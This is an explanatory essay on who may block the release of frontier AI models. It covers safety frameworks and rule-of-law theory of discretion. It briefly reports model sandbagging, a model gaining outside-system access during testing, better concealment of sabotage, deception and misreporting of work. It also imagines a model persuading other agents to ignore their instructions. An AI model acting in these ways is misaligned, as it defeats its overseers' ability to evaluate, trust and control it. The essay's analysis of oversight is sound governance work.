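# How much discretion safety officers and auditors should have to block the release of AI models

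## Who decides whether an AI model is released

A release decision is a company's decision to make a new AI model available, delay it, or hold it back. For most software, the main question is whether the product works. The most capable AI models can write code, help plan experiments and act on a computer with little supervision, so their makers also have to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, or could do damage on its own. A safety officer, a committee of the board or an auditor may answer these questions. A safety officer is an employee who judges whether a model meets the company's safety policy. An auditor is an outside person or body that examines the company's models or practices and reports a finding.

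Most leading developers have partly answered this question in advance by publishing a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. The policies differ a good deal, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they tend to share, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

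A framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and has two levels in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the first area if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, the level for dangers with no precedent.

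### From the end of training to release

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron, whose path to release follows OpenAI's framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026.

Engineers begin with automated tests. For each test, the company has already chosen a warning score, which suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. The engineers use a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best supporting software they have, since a capable attacker would try to do the same. If Heron lands a few points below the warning score in biology, the reviewers still have to judge whether the tests were hard enough. Other people might get more out of Heron with better tools or more time, so OpenAI treats any single round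 of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also do worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers have to decide how far to trust a reassuring score and whether to pay for slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts.

The results go into a Capabilities Report, and an internal group of reviewers then makes a second judgement, about whether Heron has crossed a threshold. The scores inform this decision, but OpenAI also asks for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It seems to have little choice, because no test directly measures "meaningful" help to a novice. In early August 2026, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical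 level in cybersecurity. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence and concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet that level. Anthropic, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Heron's reviewers ask for more biology tests and conclude that the model has reached High. The company now needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways Heron could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. The protections might include training Heron to refuse, monitoring what users ask for, and checking the identity of customers who want fuller access. If hired testers got past the refusals twice in a month, someone would have to decide whether the safeguards still met OpenAI's standard,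 which is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff set a target for each safeguard when they select it, but the framework has no overall figure for "sufficiently", so the person deciding has to choose one or make the judgment without one.

One remedy is to add a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous somewhat before the evidence requires it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for these models calls for such margins and that companies often leave them out.

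The reviewers can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose different conditions. OpenAI tells them to keep any further demands as targeted and undisruptive as they can. A blocking decision is therefore often milder than an outright refusal, since it includes any decision that stops or delays a deployment or allows it only on conditions. OpenAI released Astra on conditions. It judged the model's safeguards sufficient but planned tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

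At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. This involves a fourth judgement, whether the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI does not list benefits among the things its reviewers weigh, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. For Heron, that could mean weighing faster vaccine research against a small and poorly known chance of a deliberate epidemic. The argument may also concern marginal risk, which is the risk Heron adds to that from other available models. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, holding Heron back may achieve little. But if every company adopts this reasoning, it can justify almost any release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic attach extra conditions to its use.

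There is also no agreed way to add up different risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. They also note that the Federal Aviation Administration, a public regulator, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation, whereas AI companies mostly apply their own thresholds.

Some developers hope to make release decisions more rigorous with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues are more wary, because an argument about known hazards cannot rule out unknown ones and may create a false sense of safety. Someone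 would also still have to decide whether a safety case is convincing.

After release, staff watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair safeguards that users have learned to get around. If the evidence changes, the company can revisit the earlier judgements and add protections, narrow access or withdraw the model.

### Advice, certificates, vetoes and overrides

"The safety team blocked it" can describe several quite different arrangements.

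The weakest power is the power to advise. The reviewer reports that Heron is not ready, and the executive may release it anyway. Advice can still carry a lot of weight, especially where it leaves a written record that the executive would not want to explain later. OpenAI's reviewers have this power, and the company's leadership can reject their recommendation or decide without them.

A certifier can block a release by withholding a certificate only if the rules forbid releasing a model without one. The certifier checks the model against stated conditions and refuses to sign if it falls short, which stops the release for the time being. The company can fix the fault and reapply or, if the rules permit, go to a different certifier. Building inspectors have roughly this kind of power. An inspector can refuse to pass a staircase but has no general authority over whether the building should exist.

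A veto is a power to stop a release, and no one else in the process can set the veto aside. If Heron's safety officer has one, the chief executive can argue, offer more safeguards or wait, but cannot launch. An override is a superior's decision to proceed against a safety officer's or reviewer's finding, or to stop what they had approved. A cautious board uses an override when it halts a launch its own reviewers had cleared, as OpenAI's board has the authority to do, though people tend to picture only a reckless executive ignoring a warning.

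These powers are hard to tell apart from outside the company, because either can stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). Her statement leaves open whether the finding bound the chief executive or persuaded him, which would be clear only if he had disagreed with it.

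Power also differs from discretion, which is the range of choices the rules leave open to the person deciding. An officer with a veto may have almost no discretion, if the rules require her to use it whenever a model fails a particular test and forbid her to use it otherwise. An adviser with no power may be free to give any advice.

### Inside the company, outside it, and beyond recall

Deployment means making a model available to the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment for employees' practical work, and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

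The company would probably have been using Heron internally well before the public launch. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about how they decide on public releases. A check made only before public launch can therefore come too late. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, an episode the company calls the Hugging Face incident, after the AI platform involved. OpenAI then paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, likewise warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing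 their models. Anthropic's policy covers certain internally deployed models, at a minimum those the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The furthest step is to release a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. When a company keeps the weights and lets people use Heron over the internet, it can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the model or switch it off. It can't undo what users have already learned, but it can stop further requests. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run Heron on their own machines, and the company can't recall the copies. People with copies can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and they are beyond the reach of monitoring and account bans, on which a Safeguards Report may rely heavily. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing the weights can make earlier reports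 out of date, and testers should try retraining the model if its weights will be released.

### Two kinds of mistake

Whoever judges Heron can make two kinds of mistake. One is a false block, which stops a model that was safe enough to release. The other is a missed danger, in which the company allows a model it should have stopped.

A false block first hurts the company, which loses sales and time. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates these losses, though nobody outside the company can say whether it was a false block. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent, since it planned to build later versions on the same base model. A false block also hurts would-be users. Without Heron, a security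 team may never learn of flaws in its own network that the model could have helped it find.

The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on strangers. The company may lose customers and face lawsuits, but no company could compensate for the harms that OpenAI's framework covers. Jackson concludes that governments should assess the models and decide, because companies have strong financial reasons to release them. One argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that it usually sees a danger first and knows the model best. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that as a reason for strong controls at the developer's end, but warns of "authority without consequence", where the party that decides does not live with the results. Wang was writing about AI developers that control what their business customers may do, but the worry applies equally to an auditor, who loses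 none of the revenue if she blocks Heron and, unless the law makes her liable, suffers little of the harm if she passes it.

Detailed rules for safety officers and auditors would make release decisions more predictable and leave less room for bias or pressure, but someone has to write them before anyone has seen the model. Wide discretion lets officers and auditors respond to dangers that the rules do not cover, but it also lets them block or approve a release for reasons that nobody else can check. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded some increases in misaligned behaviour, including a better ability to conceal sabotage, and judged that none of them affected the decision to deploy. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more prone to deception than its predecessors and withheld it. GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been worse, but without a common scale, an outsider cannot tell how much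 of the difference between the two decisions came from the models and how much from the people judging them.

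## The principle that law, not the officer's own opinion, should decide

In the nineteenth century, innkeepers and laundry owners needed permission to run their businesses, and officials sometimes refused it for reasons that nobody could check. Their lawsuits led judges to describe how an official may use discretion. The judges' answer is part of the rule of law, the principle that people who hold power should use it under general, public rules known beforehand, and should be held to them. Licensing a business closely resembles approving the release of an AI model, since in both someone decides in advance whether an activity is safe enough to allow.

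### Two refused licences

In September 1887 William Bedding asked the licensing magistrates of Kendal, in the north of England, to renew the licence of the Lowbridge Inn, and they refused. Papers Past's *An Important Licensing Decision*, an 1891 newspaper report, describes the appeals that followed. The inn's owner, Susannah Sharp, argued that magistrates could consider the needs of a neighbourhood when they first granted a licence but not when they renewed one. A higher bench turned her down because of the inn's distance from police supervision and the character and needs of the area. She lost two more appeals, then lost in the House of Lords, Britain's highest court at the time, in March 1891.

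Lawyers remember *Sharp v Wakefield* for what the Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, said about discretion when he ruled against Sharp. He said officials must use it "according to the rules of reason and justice, not according to private opinion". They must follow "law, and not humour" (meaning mood), and stay within the limits expected of "an honest man competent to the discharge of his office". He took much of this from older cases.

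The famous words therefore come from a decision that upheld a wide power. Magistrates could close an inn whose landlord had done nothing wrong, for instance because they thought the district did not need it. The Home Secretary confirmed this to Parliament and added that the government had no authority to instruct magistrates (Hansard, 1903). But magistrates could not refuse licences simply because they disapproved of drink. The Spectator's *Temperance Terrorism*, published eight days after the judgment, pressed this point on campaigners who hoped that magistrates would now close the pubs. It also admitted that magistrates could give false reasons and that the appeal bench would depend on their view of the facts. A safety officer who distrusts her company's whole business could likewise block a model and give an inconclusive biology test as the reason.

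The U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, decided in 1886, concerned officials who gave no reason for their decisions. San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of the city's board of supervisors. Of the city's 320 laundries, about 310 were wooden and Chinese immigrants owned about 240. Yick Wo had run his for 22 years. Fire wardens had approved his stoves and a health officer had approved his drains. The supervisors refused him anyway, and he went to jail for operating without their consent. They also refused some 200 other Chinese owners, while granting every application but one from people who were not Chinese.

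The Court found fault with both the ordinance and the supervisors. The ordinance gave the supervisors "a naked and arbitrary power" because it set no condition that an owner could meet to get consent. If a well-qualified owner had sued, the supervisors could have answered that the law let them refuse "without reason and without responsibility". The Court contrasted this with tavern licences, which often depend on whether the applicant is a fit person. "Fit" is vague, but the official still has to judge the applicant against it. The plain racial discrimination was enough to free Yick Wo, so the case is stronger authority against biased enforcement than against open-ended powers in general.

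The Kendal magistrates had wide discretion and used it lawfully, so discretion isn't arbitrary just because it is wide. They had to decide whether there was a good licensing reason to refuse, while the San Francisco supervisors only had to decide whether they consented. If the safety officer has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model as dangerous as Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, she is in the magistrates' position. A rule that Heron may launch "with the safety officer's consent", with no test for when she should give it, would give her the supervisors' power.

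### What a rule needs before it can guide anyone

A rule can contain a question and still be useless to the people who must follow it. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made this point in 1964 with a story about King Rex, who tries to make law for his subjects and keeps failing. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) lists the eight requirements Fuller drew from Rex's failures. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI company's release policy.

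| Requirement | What it asks | How a release policy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Law takes the form of general rules | Executives decide model by model |
| Publicity | People can find out what the law is | Only three executives have seen the policy |
| Prospectivity | Law governs later conduct, not past conduct | The company picks its threshold after seeing the scores |
| Clarity | People can understand it | The policy forbids "excessive risk" and defines nothing |
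| Consistency | Laws do not contradict each other | One rule requires testers to remove the model's refusals and another forbids it |
| Feasibility | People are able to comply | The policy demands proof that a model can never cause harm |
| Constancy | Law does not change too fast | The company rewrites the policy before every launch |
| Congruence | Officials apply the law as written | The officer waives a required report for a favoured team |

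Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) quotes Fuller's view that a total failure to meet any one of his requirements for law leaves a ruler with no legal system. Partial failures are common and often sensible. For example, an AI company has good reason to keep its exact test questions secret, because it might otherwise train a model on the answers, perhaps unintentionally. It can still publish the threshold and the kind of test it uses.

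Fuller also called the eight requirements a kind of morality, continuing a dispute with the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had argued in a 1957 lecture for keeping law and morals apart. Hart thought the requirements were only rules of efficiency, and that a poisoner could have similar rules for poisoning well. Fuller answered that judging people by secret or retroactive rules treats their ability to govern themselves as if it did not matter. Whichever of them was right, a company's engineers who learn after a year's work that the threshold has moved have had no chance to build a model that would meet it.

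Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, agreed that law should let people plan their lives and connected this with human dignity. But he insisted that the rule of law is only one virtue a legal system can have. Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) describes his comparison of the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. A release policy could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements and still let through a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

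Raz later came to think that the rule of law tends to ensure that a government acts with the manifest intention of serving the people it governs, and that honest mistakes about their interests do not violate it. By that standard, an officer who honestly misjudges Heron has made an ordinary mistake, but one who clears it to protect the share price has abused her position, even if Heron turns out to be harmless.

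### Where the standard ends and the officer's choice begins

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued in the 1960s that people use the word "discretion" in different senses. An official has weak discretion if she must apply a standard that takes judgement, or if nobody can reverse her decision. She has strong discretion if no standard set by the authority she serves controls her decision. Suppose a policy requires the safety officer to block Heron unless the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. Her discretion is weak, even though two competent officers could disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard. She would have strong discretion if the policy let her block any model she chose.

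Dworkin thought that judges never have strong discretion, because legal principles still bind them when no detailed rule settles a case. Hart replied in the postscript to *The Concept of Law* that judges must exercise discretion, because even a judge who tries to extend the spirit of the existing law must at some point choose among analogies.

Heron's reviewers could easily face this problem when they compare the help it gives a novice with the help available from the tools of 2021. Suppose that Heron gives a novice no information beyond what is in a good textbook, but helps her for weeks by checking photographs of her work and pointing out her mistakes. Heron adds little if it should be likened to a textbook, but a lot if it should be likened to a private tutor, whom few novices had in 2021. The purpose of the threshold probably favours the second comparison, but someone still has to choose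 between them.

Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* brought to light a 1956 essay in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule. He thought sound discretion was fully consistent with the rule of law. Dajović's *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* explains that Hart also distinguished express from tacit discretion. OpenAI gives its reviewers express discretion when it asks for their "holistic judgment". They use tacit discretion, which is harder for an outsider to notice, when they decide what "meaningful" help includes. A company that replaces an open judgement with a page of definitions may only turn express discretion into tacit discretion.

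### Confining, structuring and checking

Some lawyers would still like to remove as much discretion as possible. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey thought official discretion was at odds with the rule of law. An essay on criminal law from the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, similarly argues that people should be able to predict how an official will use power without knowing who the official is. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, called Dicey's version extravagant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, his reason was that a modern state cannot run without discretion. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Davis proposed three ways to limit it instead.

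The first is to confine discretion, which means setting its limits. Heron's safety officer might be allowed to block a release over the risk of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not over the model's politics or price. She might also need the board's agreement to hold a release for more than thirty days.

Structuring governs how she decides within those boundaries. The company could publish her criteria, require written findings and ask her to treat earlier decisions as precedents. If she cleared last year's model because of a laboratory study and now rejects Heron after an equally reassuring one, she would have to explain why she decided differently.

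Checking means that someone else, such as a second officer, a board committee or an outside reviewer, examines the decision. The Spectator's worry about false reasons applies here, because a reviewer who gets the facts only from the safety officer can find a flaw in her reasoning but will probably not notice that she left out a test result.

In the English case *Gardner v Jay* (1885), Lord Justice Bowen said that if Parliament gives a tribunal a discretion without stating the grounds for using it, judges should not invent rules to limit it. The risk of such rules depends largely on who writes them. If a board gives its safety officer an open power to deal with unforeseen dangers, and the chief executive then issues twelve pages on when she may use it, he may have removed most of that power.

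### Whether a company's policy counts as law

This principle assumes that the officer has some law to follow. Inside a company, her instructions could come from a statute, a contract, the company's charter or a policy that its executives wrote, and these differ mainly in who can change them. The company cannot change a statute. If it has promised an investor or a customer to follow its safety framework, it needs that party's agreement to drop the promise, although the party may never enforce it. Amending the charter, the company's founding document, usually takes a formal vote. The executives who have to follow a policy may be able to replace it whenever they prefer a different one.

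Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, wanted the sovereign to publish common rules for everybody but not to be subject to them. Some theorists call this rule by law, as distinct from the rule of law. A safety framework that the chief executive can amend just before a launch is close to this, because it constrains the engineers and the safety officer but not the chief executive. Such a framework is still worth having, since staff can plan around it while it lasts and outsiders can see what changed when an amendment is published. The company could make it firmer by applying each amendment only to models whose training starts afterwards. A legislature could also require the company to obey its published framework.

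A more basic doubt is whether the principle applies to private companies at all. *Rule of law a basic account* defines it in terms of officials who use the state's power to coerce. The Stanford survey describes a common presumption that private people may do anything the law does not forbid, whereas the state may act only with legal authority. On this view, a company owes nobody an explanation for withholding its own product. Fuller himself distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a superior tells people how to carry out the superior's goals. A chief executive's orders to staff look much more like managerial direction than law.

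However, courts do control some private discretion, especially where one person holds a power for the benefit of others. In *Tempest v Lord Camoys* (1882), the judge explained that a court will not force trustees to use a power that a will has left entirely to them, but will stop them from using it improperly. A safety officer is not legally the public's trustee, but companies tell the public that they have such officers to protect it, and no one else represents the people at risk from Heron when its release is decided.

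How far the principle applies to auditors depends on whether their findings can block a release. It hardly applies when a company hires an auditor for an opinion that it is free to ignore. But if a statute forbids release without the auditor's certificate, the auditor is doing much the same job as the Kendal magistrates and should be under the same restraint, even if she works for a private firm and the developer pays for the audit.

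### When the officer thinks that the rule is wrong

An officer can usually follow the rules and her own opinion at once. The principle matters most when they conflict, and with Heron this could happen in two opposite ways.

In one case, Heron stays below every threshold, but the safety officer notices that copies of it can persuade other companies' AI agents to ignore their instructions. The framework doesn't cover this, and she thinks the result could be catastrophic. In the other, Heron crosses the biology threshold, but she finds that it did so only because the test counts some harmless textbook answers as dangerous. She is sure Heron is safe, but the policy forbids release until the company has built safeguards, which will take four months.

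One reason to follow the rule in both cases is that other people need to predict what the officer will do. John Locke wanted settled, published laws because he did not want to live at the mercy of other people's "sudden thoughts". The Stanford survey points out that his worry extended to people thinking as carefully as they could, so an officer's sincerity and expertise don't remove it. In Sharp's time, magistrates had renewed publicans' licences so regularly that, according to The Spectator, inns sold for enormous sums. The buyers then discovered that no rule protected them. A hospital that plans its network security around Heron's launch would be taking a similar risk.

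Rules also make it easier to treat like cases alike, such as two companies with the same test results. And they give the decision some legitimacy. Nobody outside the company chose its safety officer, but the public can at least read a published framework and object to it, and can vote out the legislators who passed a statute.

The last argument is that a written policy helps a safety officer resist pressure. Aristotle observed that lawmakers have a long time to think, while courts must decide at short notice. A safety officer decides in launch week, when her colleagues' bonuses may depend on her decision and a rival may have just announced its own model. She can more easily tell the chief executive that the policy forbids the launch than that she has a bad feeling about it.

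Plato objected that law is like a stubborn person who allows no departure from his rules even after the situation has changed. The comparison suits AI rather well, since a company may write its thresholds a year or more before it has the model they will govern. Aristotle's criticism was milder. He accepted general rules but recognised that they give the wrong result in some cases, which a judge should settle by *epieikeia*, or equity. He wanted as few such cases as possible.

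Predictable rules can also be easier to evade. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended the rule of law, valued known rules partly because they let people plan. But a company can use that knowledge to get past the rules, by training Heron until it scores just under the warning level, or by splitting a dangerous ability between two models that each pass. An officer who may look only at the score has to clear the models in both cases. Some critics also fear that a strong attachment to rules wears away officials' moral judgement, and an officer who has spent years filling in checklists may not notice what Heron is doing to the other agents.

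In *The Queen v Boteler*, which Lord Halsbury cited, magistrates refused to enforce an Act because they thought it unjust in principle. A higher court ordered them to enforce it, even though the statute had left the matter to their discretion. An officer who blocks Heron because she has always found the biology threshold too lenient is in the same position, because she is rejecting a choice that the framework's writers made. But the writers made no choice about models that subvert other companies' agents. If their stated purpose was to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, an officer who blocks Heron over this danger can argue that she is carrying out the framework.

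Officers will be tempted to call every disagreement a gap in the rules. A rough check is whether the officer's reason would also have blocked models she cleared before. If she cleared Heron's predecessor even though it did the same thing to other agents, her objection may reflect a change in her opinion rather than a gap in the rules.

A company could prepare for this case by writing special powers into its rules beforehand, which is one of the approaches to emergencies in the Stanford survey. The policy might let the officer hold any model for two weeks if she believes it could cause harm on the scale the framework covers, but by a route the framework omits. The hold would then lapse unless the board renewed it. The known drawback of emergency powers is that people get used to them, so the company would have to watch how often she used hers.

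If she has no such power, she should first tell the board and ask it to change the rule. If the board refuses and she still has good evidence of a catastrophe, the principle does not require her to help bring it about. Raz's view allows for this, because it treats the rule of law as one virtue among several, and a grave enough danger can outweigh it. But she should be open about what she is doing. If she invents a problem with the biology tests, nobody can check her real reason, and the next officer who does this may have a worse one.

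The case for obedience is much stronger when the officer thinks that a forbidden release is safe. Her opinion now agrees with what the company wants, so she has more reason to suspect that pressure has shaped it. A mistaken release could also be impossible to undo. Rather than ignore the threshold, she would do better to correct the test in writing, have someone with no stake in the launch review the correction, and apply the corrected test to every model from then on. This may take weeks, and the delay could do serious harm if attackers are already exploiting flaws that Heron would have found. The company can reduce that harm with a fast procedure for exceptions, but the officer should not decide them alone.

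### Discretion only to be stricter

The difference between the two cases suggests a compromise in which the rules set a minimum and the officer may be stricter but never more lenient. OpenAI already has a similar arrangement, under which a committee of its board may halt a release that the thresholds allow. One-way discretion is appealing because the public never gets less protection than the rules require. It lets an officer respond to new dangers and to attempts to game the rules, and an executive who pressures her cannot obtain a release that the rules forbid.

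Yet both old licensing cases were about refusals. Yick Wo had satisfied the fire wardens and the health officer, and the supervisors wronged him by demanding more. The Supreme Court also drew on a Maryland case about a Baltimore ordinance that let the mayor order the removal of any steam engine. The Maryland judges noted that such an order could ruin one business and benefit its neighbours, and that its motives would be "easy of concealment". An auditor who blocks Heron likewise sends some of its customers to a rival, whatever her reasons. Similar objections apply to the US government, which blocked releases in 2026 without publishing its criteria.

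It can also be unclear whether discretion makes a rule stricter or more lenient. San Francisco's ordinance banned laundries in wooden buildings unless the supervisors consented, so on paper they had discretion only to be lenient. Because nearly every laundry was in a wooden building, however, they could in practice close almost any laundry they liked. A release policy can give an officer the same power either by allowing Heron's release unless she objects or by forbidding it unless she agrees. A stricter decision also doesn't always make people safer, since wrongly blocking a release can leave flaws in their networks unrepaired.

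One-way discretion therefore answers the objection for the people the rules protect, but not for those who want to release or use the model. How much this matters depends on where the officer's power comes from. Inside a company the objection is fairly weak, because the company created the officer's job and agreed to her power, and nobody has a right to make it sell a product. Its interests also differ from Yick Wo's. The Stanford survey notes that a state's liberty matters less than a person's, and the same seems true of a large company, which has money at stake but no dignity of the kind that concerned Fuller. The company can still fairly expect the officer to give reasons, if only so that its engineers know what to fix.

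The objection is stronger against an auditor whose certificate the law requires, because the developer has not agreed to her power and its rivals may have more relaxed auditors. When she goes beyond the written thresholds, she should have to answer a specific question, as the officials who licensed taverns did. The question might be whether the model could cause harm on the scale the rules address, in a way they do not test for. Her discretion would then be weak in Dworkin's sense, and a reviewer could ask what evidence she had for her answer. She would still sometimes block safe models, and how much harm this does depends on how often she is wrong and how cautious she is.

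## What internal safety officers and board committees are empowered to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on who may block a model's release. At Anthropic, one employee shares the final decision with the chief executive. OpenAI's internal reviewers can only advise the chief executive, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release. The extent of these powers is hard to determine at both companies, because some of them depend on who interprets the rules and some come from documents that OpenAI has not published.

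### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying it out. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

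Suppose Anthropic had built Heron, and the chief executive wanted to release it but the officer did not. The policy has no tie-break, but the natural reading is that Heron could not launch, because both of them have to approve the report and the officer has a separate duty to approve deployment decisions. That would give her a veto, though it may not be a secure one, since the policy has no rules on who appoints the officer, how long she serves or who can remove her. If the chief executive can replace her, he can get around her veto by looking for an officer who will reach a different finding on Heron.

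Her position is even less clear because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If Heron were ready two months after the last report, the joint approval of that report might not cover it. The release would then depend on the officer's own duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and she would probably have to work out for herself which ones are relevant.

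She has the authority to do so, because her duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This expressly gives her discretion, which has become wide as Anthropic has moved away from detailed requirements. The company used to list the controls that a model would need at each future level of ability. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks what kind of argument for safety a developer should be able to make. Two officers are much more likely to disagree about whether an argument is strong than about whether a listed control is in place.

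The policy gives the officer many opportunities to argue for a block but seldom requires one. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. One of its few firm duties to delay applies when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

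Some of her other duties could matter as much as the final decision. She reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and checks whether the safety work gets enough resources. An officer who first hears of Heron's launch date in launch week is in a weak position because the company may already have promised the model to customers. If she reads the contract six months earlier, she can insist on a clause that makes delivery depend on the safety review.

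Other people can check what she does. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to her or to at least one executive who does not work under her. If the complaint is about her, they must also have the option of taking it to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees also receive the complete Risk Report, so many informed colleagues could notice if she cleared Heron on weak evidence, although none of them could stop the release.

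### When Anthropic's board and Trust must agree

Anthropic's directors ordinarily learn of an approval after it is made. The chief executive and the officer send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can choose directors. The board has general authority over the company, so it could presumably still step in, but the policy does not require the release to wait for the board.

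As an exception, Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. A company could defend almost any release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model, so it makes sense to have people further from the launch examine that argument.

The weakness is that the policy does not let the board or the Trust decide whether the argument has played a major role, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job. The officer and the chief executive can therefore decide whether their own decision has to go higher. They could rest the case for Heron mainly on its benefits to medicine and mention the rival only in passing. Anthropic avoided this problem in another part of the same policy. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version of a report leaves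 out too much, and for the most capable models the company must then get an outside review. A similar rule for marginal risk would let the Trust take over a decision that the executives had kept for themselves.

The Trust gained several powers in April 2026. It now receives regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers help it stay informed, but they do not let it stop a release.

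The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board decides on them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. The chief executive therefore can't rewrite the policy by himself just before a launch, but he needs only the board's agreement. The changes have also come quickly. Anthropic adopted five versions between late February and early July 2026, of which the first was a complete rewrite and the other four were narrower revisions. One of these revisions reduced the number of people who must see the complete Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The Trust has no vote on amendments, so the board could in principle consult it and then abolish its right to approve decisions based on marginal risk.

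### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company would judge Heron. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the post is supposed to rotate.

The group itself decides whether the company's Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm and affect everything the company goes on to test. However, it can only advise on the release itself, and under an appendix to the framework it cannot "filibuster" by withholding its advice.

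OpenAI says the one-year terms bring in fresh perspectives while reappointment preserves experience, which is reasonable. But one-year terms also mean that the chief executive never has to dismiss a troublesome member. A reviewer who opposed Heron in March could find in June that nobody had renewed her term. Anthropic's officer may be no safer, but colleagues would at least notice her removal.

OpenAI documents its decisions and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive material. So an executive who released Heron against the group's advice would have to expect employees to find out.

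The chief executive also has more control over the rules than his counterpart at Anthropic. The group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Under the ordinary decision process, the chief executive or his delegate then makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

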